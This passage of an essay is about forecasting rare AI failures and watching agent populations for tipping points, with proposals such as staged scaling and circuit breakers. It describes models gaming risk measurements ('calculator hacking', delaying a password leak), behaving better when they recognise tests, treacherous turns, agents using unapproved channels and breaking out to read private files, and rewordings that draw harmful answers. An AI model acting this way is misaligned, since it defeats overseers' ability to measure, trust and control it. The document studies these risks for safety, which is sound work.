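Better estimates for each query do not help if the test contains the wrong queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains when the tail method's estimates are likely to be too high or too low. An earlier version appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*.

The forecast typically overestimates risk. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,001 query. That query's true rarity varies from one test to another, but on the logarithmic scale the method uses, it is on average rarer than one in 1,001. The fitted line therefore makes risk appear to rise faster than it does.

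The forecast can be dangerously wrong when the model is much more likely to fail on a rare type of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual file format, and the agent deletes the file half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, in which case the fitted line would describe only the other formats, however carefully it was fitted. In a million daily uses, the agent would encounter about 100 of these files and delete about 50. The crude 3/n ceiling would still hold, because it allows for up to 3,000 failures a day from any cause.

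Schwarzer and Niekum found that this type of error can be common with real queries. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

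Their solution is to train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, so a typical error became roughly eight times smaller. The highest chance of a leak also fell.

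A model trained to be predictable could become predictably bad. When the researchers left out a safeguard against this and did not vary the split, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A model might also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked full replies for this and found no leaks after training, but they tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

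### New users, attackers and models that recognise tests

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries. OpenAI has checked how much this matters by replaying real conversations. It takes recent ones with its current model, removes a reply and has the new model write another. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and finalised their predictions before looking at the real rates.

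OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They did better on the behaviours that changed most, which developers most need to know about.

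The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, changes in what people asked would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, but the forecasts were for successive versions of the same chatbot, and people might use an entirely new kind of agent in less predictable ways.

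OpenAI also does not expect replaying conversations to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a behaviour that occurred once in 200,000 messages would have occurred 12,500 times a day.

Attackers are harder to forecast than ordinary users because they search for queries that work. In the worked example, the riskiest of a million queries has a 1 in 45 chance of producing a failure. An attacker who found that query and asked it 100 times would have about a 90% chance of causing at least one failure. Attackers can also rephrase a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to break any safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobia, one rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

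Jones and colleagues could still use a sample of rewordings to forecast the worst case among the unseen ones. But they split the rewordings at random, so different versions of the same question could appear in both groups. This makes the task easier than forecasting the effect of rewordings that attackers have not yet invented. They also tested only attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers.

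A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled traditional test sets as tests almost 100% of the time, but did so for only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Realistic queries therefore remove many of the clues. They may still fail to expose a model that would misbehave only when given an opportunity that no ordinary conversation offers, as in a treacherous turn. Its chance of misbehaving could be close to zero on every test query, so there would be no trend to extrapolate.

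ARC hopes to address this by studying a model's internal activity, without needing to find an input that makes it fail. It gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns any input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. So far, ARC's methods have performed worse than importance sampling, and they have been tested only on models with up to four layers and single-token outputs.

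### What separate queries cannot show

These methods work best for harm that seems sudden because an agent with a steady failure rate is handling many more queries. If the test queries are representative, a developer can often forecast such failures to within about a factor of ten before any occur. Such a forecast would not show that society is losing its resilience, because it estimates how often an agent fails, not how well a hospital or bank would cope.

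Forecasting from small tests also becomes less reliable when failures share a cause. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries as a first approximation that assumes independence. The assumption matters even more for tasks with several steps. Suppose an attack has two stages and each succeeds in 1% of tests. If the stages are independent, one attack in 10,000 succeeds. But Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a hidden condition could determine the outcome of both stages. If a misconfigured server lets the agent through both stages 1% of the time, one attack in 100 succeeds. Testing each stage separately would show a 1% success rate in either case.

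Interaction between agents creates a more basic problem, because one agent's output can become another agent's query. Suppose an agent working alone takes a forbidden shortcut in one task in a million, but follows another agent's shortcut 20% of the time. An ordinary test would contain no messages from agents that had taken the shortcut, so it would miss this rare and dangerous kind of query. Unlike in the file-format example, where the number of dangerous queries depends on users, the agents produce these queries themselves, so each failure can lead to more.

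As in the earlier example of an unsafe plan, four contacts per agent would turn one failure into about five on average, and six could make the failures self-sustaining. Multiplying the single-agent rate by a fixed number therefore doesn't give the right answer. The formula for aggregate risk cannot include this effect because it assumes that one query's outcome doesn't change another's probability of failure.

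Testers could put messages from misbehaving agents into the test, and the methods above could then measure the 20% accurately. But testers would still need to know how many agents each message reaches and how agents respond after a history of real contact. This is why Magistrali and Shani needed records from interacting agents to forecast attacks on groups.

A tester could instead treat a whole group of agents as one trial. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their method could work on any test with a pass or fail result, including long exchanges, so in principle it could estimate how often a group fails. Under the 3/n rule, after 300 clean runs with groups of 16 agents, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such groups fail. But this result applies only to groups of 16. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, groups of that size die out and groups of 500 tend to grow, so even a million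 clean runs with 16 agents would not rule out a takeoff with 500.

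## Warning signs, and raising scale in steps

If small tests cannot rule out a threshold, an operator can still watch for signs that a growing system is close to tipping, and add agents slowly enough to stop in time. The best-known sign is critical slowing down, in which some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point.

### Why recovery slows down

A 2009 review by Marten Scheffer and others, included in Dakos's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011), compares a system to a ball in a valley. In a deep valley, a nudged ball soon rolls back to the bottom. As the system approaches a tipping point, the valley becomes shallower, so the ball takes longer to return and a smaller nudge can push it out.

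Suppose 10% of a company's agents normally skip a safety check, and a misleading message raises this to 14%. If the increase shrinks at a rate λ, a fraction e^(−λt) of it remains after time t. After one day, about 1.5 of the four extra percentage points remain if λ is 1 per day, and about 3.6 remain if λ is 0.1 per day.

Small random disturbances affect most systems all the time, so slow recovery should also show up in ordinary records. It changes two statistics:

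autocorrelation over time t = e^(−λt)

variance = s/(2λ)

Autocorrelation is the correlation between the system's state at one moment and its state a time t later. Variance measures how widely the state fluctuates. Random disturbances add variance at a steady rate s, and recovery removes it at a rate of 2λ times the current variance, so the variance settles at s/(2λ). If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, autocorrelation over one time unit rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and variance becomes ten times as large.

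The formula that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to agents choosing between two opinions shows what this could look like. Suppose a group has settled on opinion B, the agents follow the majority with strength β = 2, and their bias h towards A slowly increases. The balance of opinion, m, changes at a rate of tanh(β(m + h)) − m, where each agent answers once per time unit on average. Near the value of m at which the group settles, a small disturbance therefore shrinks at the rate λ = 1 − β(1 − m²).

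| Bias towards A | Share supporting B | Recovery rate λ | Autocorrelation over one time unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96.5% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 93.7% | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 90.1% | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 0.265 | 86.9% | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.27 | The group switches to A | | |

An operator who watched only the share of agents supporting B would see it fall by about ten percentage points before the switch. Over the same range, recovery becomes about eight times slower.

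### Evidence from lakes and the climate

Researchers have found critical slowing down in controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells, and some of the best evidence from nature comes from lakes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing, but the food web was already reorganising when they appeared.

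A related sign is flickering, when a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in the new one. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes sediment from a lake that had swung between clear and murky water for years before it stayed murky.

Dakos also reports that autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate, including the shift about 34 million years ago that left Antarctica covered in ice. The researchers chose these periods because they ended in abrupt change, so the records can't show how often a rise in autocorrelation is followed by one.

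The difference matters a lot when collapses are rare. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of collapses and in 20% of ordinary years, and one year in 100 ends in collapse. Over 100 years, the signal would give about 0.8 correct warnings and 20 false ones, so a warning would be right only about 4% of the time. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, a study of two bird species, points out that researchers usually assess these signals after they know the outcome, while a conservation manager has to act before knowing it.

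### False alarms and silent collapses

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compares five honeybee colonies that collapsed with five that survived, all in northern Italy. The colonies that collapsed had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite, while beekeepers had treated the colonies that survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

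The table shows how well three trends distinguished the two groups. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trend | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The simplest measure, falling temperature, did best but was still not very useful. At the cutoff that worked best on the 20-minute readings, it eventually set off the alarm for all ten hives. Ten hives are too few to give precise scores. But Proverbio and colleagues also simulated colonies that did have a threshold with critical slowing down, and the signals took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant. A year of data produced no lasting signal.

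*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton in nine lakes, with separate records for plant and animal plankton. Only four of the 18 records seemed to show a true tipping point, and most warning signals did no better than chance. Signals that combined records of several kinds of plankton did slightly better. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) reports that some classes of system always show warning signals, even though they have no tipping point.

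Financial markets show why it helps to track both variance and autocorrelation. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) analysed the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Variance rose strongly before all four, but autocorrelation did not. In the formula above, stronger disturbances raise s and therefore variance, while autocorrelation depends only on λ. Guttal and colleagues conclude that increasingly strong shocks probably caused the crashes while the market was still far from a tipping point.

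Rising variance might still be a useful warning, but acting on it would be costly. Over 115 years it gave 16 strong signals, seven of which were false alarms. The correct ones came three months to five years before trouble, so an investor who sold at the signal might have missed years of gains.

A collapse can also come without warning. Dakos notes that one rare, extreme event can push a system into a different state even if its recovery rate has not changed. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that the usual signals can be absent even as a simple ecological model approaches a tipping point. Recovery may slow in only some combinations of a system's parts, so someone who measures the wrong part sees nothing unusual. An operator that tracked only its agents' error rate might similarly miss a change in how the agents influence each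 other.

### One test on AI agents

Researchers have barely tested critical slowing down on AI agents. One exception is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated small communities of agents running on GPT-4o. The agents worked in factories for resources they needed to survive, and could also share resources or attack each other. In some communities, the researchers told half of the agents to reject a particular value, such as benevolence (caring for others) or tradition.

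Each community tended to settle at a high population and to collapse if it fell below a lower threshold. The table compares the distance between these two levels with the autocorrelation of the population from one day to the next. The last column shows how long a disturbance would take to shrink by half, calculated from the autocorrelation with the formula above.

| Value that half the agents rejected | Distance to threshold, in agents | Autocorrelation | Implied half-life |
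|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 days |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 days |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 days |

The communities closest to their threshold recovered most slowly, as the theory predicts. Even tiny differences in autocorrelation can matter, since values of 0.985 and 0.993 imply very different recovery times.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues calculated the distances and the autocorrelations from the same simulations, and used only the runs that didn't collapse for the autocorrelations. Some runs also started well away from the population where they settled, and a long, steady climb makes each day resemble the one before, which raises autocorrelation for a different reason.

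More importantly, the study compared separate communities and did not follow one community towards collapse. In published experiments, no one appears to have pushed a population of AI agents gradually towards a tipping point and used slower recovery to predict the jump.

### What an operator could measure

AI agents may be easier to monitor than lakes because they act much faster. Suppose an operator wants to know whether autocorrelation has risen from 0.60 to 0.75. By a standard approximation, the operator needs about 190 readings at each level for the rise to be twice its standard error. At one reading a day, 190 readings would take more than six months, and use of a service growing as fast as OpenRouter would increase about eightfold in that time. But if the agents recover from disturbances within minutes, the operator could take a reading every minute and collect 190 in just over three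 hours.

Deliberately disturbing the system should give clearer results than waiting for random disturbances. Dakos found that slower recovery after a disturbance was the only warning sign that worked every time in three models of land turning into desert. The disturbance can be too small to risk tipping the system, and testing a small part of a large system may be enough.

An operator could combine such tests with four other measurements:

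| Measurement | Example | Explanation it would help detect |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Pause one tool for ten minutes and time how long the backlog takes to clear | Loss of resilience, or a group of agents nearing a tipping point |
| Peer-following | Show agents different majorities and record how often they join them | Critical mass |
| Unexpected contact | Count agents that use unapproved channels, and record what they share | Critical mass |
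| Near misses per million uses | Count harmful actions that a filter or a person stopped | A steady failure rate if the number stays flat |
| Changes in users | Check every month how many planted mistakes reviewers catch | Slow erosion of human oversight |

Suppose a hospital pauses its agents as a test, and staff take 30 minutes to clear the backlog in January but 70 minutes in June. The staff may have become too dependent on the agents, or June may have been busier. To tell which, the hospital should repeat the test at similar workloads. It should also occasionally pause the agents for longer, because a ten-minute pause shows little about how staff would cope with a two-day outage.

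An operator can check a group's recovery time against measurements of how strongly its agents follow their peers. In the opinion model, the recovery rate is 1 minus the slope of the agents' response to the majority, taken at the group's resting point. The operator could measure this slope by showing agents different majorities, then predict how quickly the group should recover from a disturbance. If the group recovers much more slowly than predicted, something else is probably affecting it, such as messages the operator doesn't know about.

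Unexpected contact between agents matters because each extra contact raises the reproduction number of bad behaviour. The operator should also look at what the agents share, since counting messages would not have revealed the rise in serious cases during one of OpenAI's training runs.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so changes in their rate show up sooner. If an operator records 40 near misses in 10 million uses one month and 160 in 20 million the next, the rate has doubled, which is far too large a change to be chance if the near misses are independent. Agents may have started to influence each other, or users may be giving them harder tasks. A new filter that catches more near misses would also raise the count, so the operator should run some old records through it to check.

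Changes in users take the longest to measure, and Li and colleagues expect trajectory neglect to hide this kind of harm. A company could plant a harmless mistake in one of every 200 reports that agents write, then record what share of these mistakes human reviewers catch. If the share falls from 90% to 60% over six months, the agents' real mistakes are more likely to get through, even if the agents make no more of them. To find out whether the agents caused the decline, the company could randomly assign some reviewers to keep writing part of their reports themselves.

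An agent preparing a treacherous turn might recover quickly, ignore its peers and cause no near misses, so none of these measurements would reliably detect it.

### Population pacing

Crawley and Tanaka propose two precautions for populations of agents that could launch more agents. One is ecological red teaming. Red teaming normally means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The ecological version tests in a controlled environment whether groups of agents could grow by themselves. Crawley and Tanaka point out that earlier red-team tests of interacting agents, including one by Microsoft with more than 100 agents, kept the population size fixed. In ecological tests, testers would measure how a group's chance of success rises with its size, how many agents each success adds and how quickly agents disappear.

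Population pacing means increasing the number of agents gradually, using these measurements to estimate the critical population and stay below it. Crawley and Tanaka see this as an addition to the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the growth of the models' abilities.

Their example of a population with a threshold of about 463 agents shows how this might work. A group breaks even if 20% of its attempts to launch more agents succeed. The operator runs 900 trials at each group size and adds two standard errors to the measured success rate to get a cautious upper limit. If the upper limit is below 20%, the operator may run that many agents in real use and test a group twice as large. If it is above 20%, the operator stops. The table assumes the measurements match the model exactly.

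| Agents in the test | Measured success | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 12.0% | Run up to 16, test 32 |
| 32 | 12.2% | 14.3% | Run up to 32, test 64 |
| 64 | 14.3% | 16.6% | Run up to 64, test 128 |
| 128 | 16.3% | 18.8% | Run up to 128, test 256 |
| 256 | 18.3% | 20.9% | Stop, and run no more than 128 |

The rule stops growth well before 463, even though the operator doesn't know where the threshold is. It also gives the operator a reason to test thoroughly. With only 100 trials at each size, the upper limit would pass 20% in the test with 64 agents, and the operator could run no more than 32.

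Crawley and Tanaka recommend re-estimating the critical population for each generation of models. Suppose an upgrade raises the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15% and changes nothing else. Their formula then gives a critical population of about 90 instead of 463, so a population of 128 that was safe before the upgrade would be above the threshold.

The tests could be dangerous, because they give larger and larger groups of agents a chance to break out, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Testers should at least use separate machines with no real passwords, and have someone outside the test who can cut the power.

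Passing this test also doesn't rule out other kinds of harm, so each increase in real use needs its own stopping rule. For example, an operator might stop adding agents if recovery time doubles, near misses per million uses rise by half, or any agent opens an unapproved channel. The operator should wait at least 3/λ between increases, by which time only about 5% of a disturbance remains. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, a simulation study, found that how fast a system is pushed towards collapse can greatly affect whether warnings are detectable.

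Reducing the number of agents to its previous level may not fix a problem, because a population with hysteresis can stay in its new state. The operator may need to stop every agent, erase their shared messages, change passwords and restart with a much smaller group. Even that may fail if the original cause remains, as happened when OpenAI erased its agents' messages.

### Automatic halts and reporting deadlines

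Stock exchanges already use automatic stopping rules, known as circuit breakers. For most of the trading day in the US, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. During the 2010 flash crash, the fall was too small to trigger the market-wide breakers of the time, but a five-second pause in trading a single contract helped steady prices. A breaker close to the source of a problem may therefore work when a wider one does not.

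The main advantage of a circuit breaker is that nobody has to decide in the moment whether a warning is serious. When a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff let the test continue. A circuit breaker set to pause all the agents whenever 20 of them used an unapproved channel within three hours would have triggered on 8 July, more than two days before the agents could read private files on Hugging Face's servers. But it is easy to choose the right rule afterwards, and a rule this strict might stop many harmless tests.

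Pausing agents can also cause harm, especially if they are managing a power grid or moving money. It may be safer to first block new agents and outside connections, and let existing agents finish or hand over their work.

Reporting laws work much more slowly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If these rules had applied, its reports would have been due on 4 August in California and 23 July in New York, but the attack had ended on 13 July.

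Even so, a fast report could warn other companies that run similar agents. The deadlines are less useful for detecting a gradual build-up, because they apply to serious incidents and not to a slow rise in near misses. Regular reports of near misses per million uses would help more, if companies counted them the same way.

### Objections to raising scale slowly

Testing large groups is expensive. The five tests in the example add up to about 446,000 attempts by individual agents, and the test with 256 agents accounts for more than half of them. At 10,000 agents, as in the Navier–Stokes run, 900 trials would require nine million attempts. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge the expense but think laboratories should run such tests before deploying groups of an untested size. As a compromise, laboratories could run fewer trials and accept a lower limit on real use.

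Companies also compete with each other, so one that waits can fall behind. Suppose use of a company's agents doubles every nine weeks, growing about 55-fold in a year. If the company pauses for two weeks at each doubling, use grows only about 26-fold and ends the year at about half that of a rival that didn't pause. Few companies would accept that voluntarily if they thought the risk was small. A rule that applied to every company would reduce this pressure, but companies in other countries might ignore it.

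Slow harms are a harder problem because they can take longer to appear than any stage lasts. If a harm takes a year to appear, a company that grows 26-fold in that year will have added most of its users before the first ones show any sign of it. Waiting a year at every stage would be safer, but hardly any company would do it. A more realistic approach is to follow the earliest users for several years and compare them with similar people who started later. Organisations could also limit the damage by keeping enough trained staff to work without agents while the evidence is gathered.

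Even a careful operator can see only its own agents. Suppose ten companies each follow the rule in the example and run 128 agents. If the agents start working together across companies, they form a population of 1,280, which is above the threshold of 463. Crawley and Tanaka's definition of a population includes existing AI systems that the agents recruit, so the count should include every collaborating agent, whichever company owns it. Darius and colleagues likewise argue that researchers need to assess systemic effects at the level of the whole system.

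*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* suggests that AI companies test how their models interact with one another's and publish the results. Governments might have to require this, since companies may be reluctant to share data. The essay also suggests a universal ID for agents, like the addresses computers use on the internet. Companies could then trace a problem back through several firms' agents and count how many were working together. People who launch agents secretly would have no reason to register them, so the count would be least reliable for the populations that Crawley and Tanaka worry about most.
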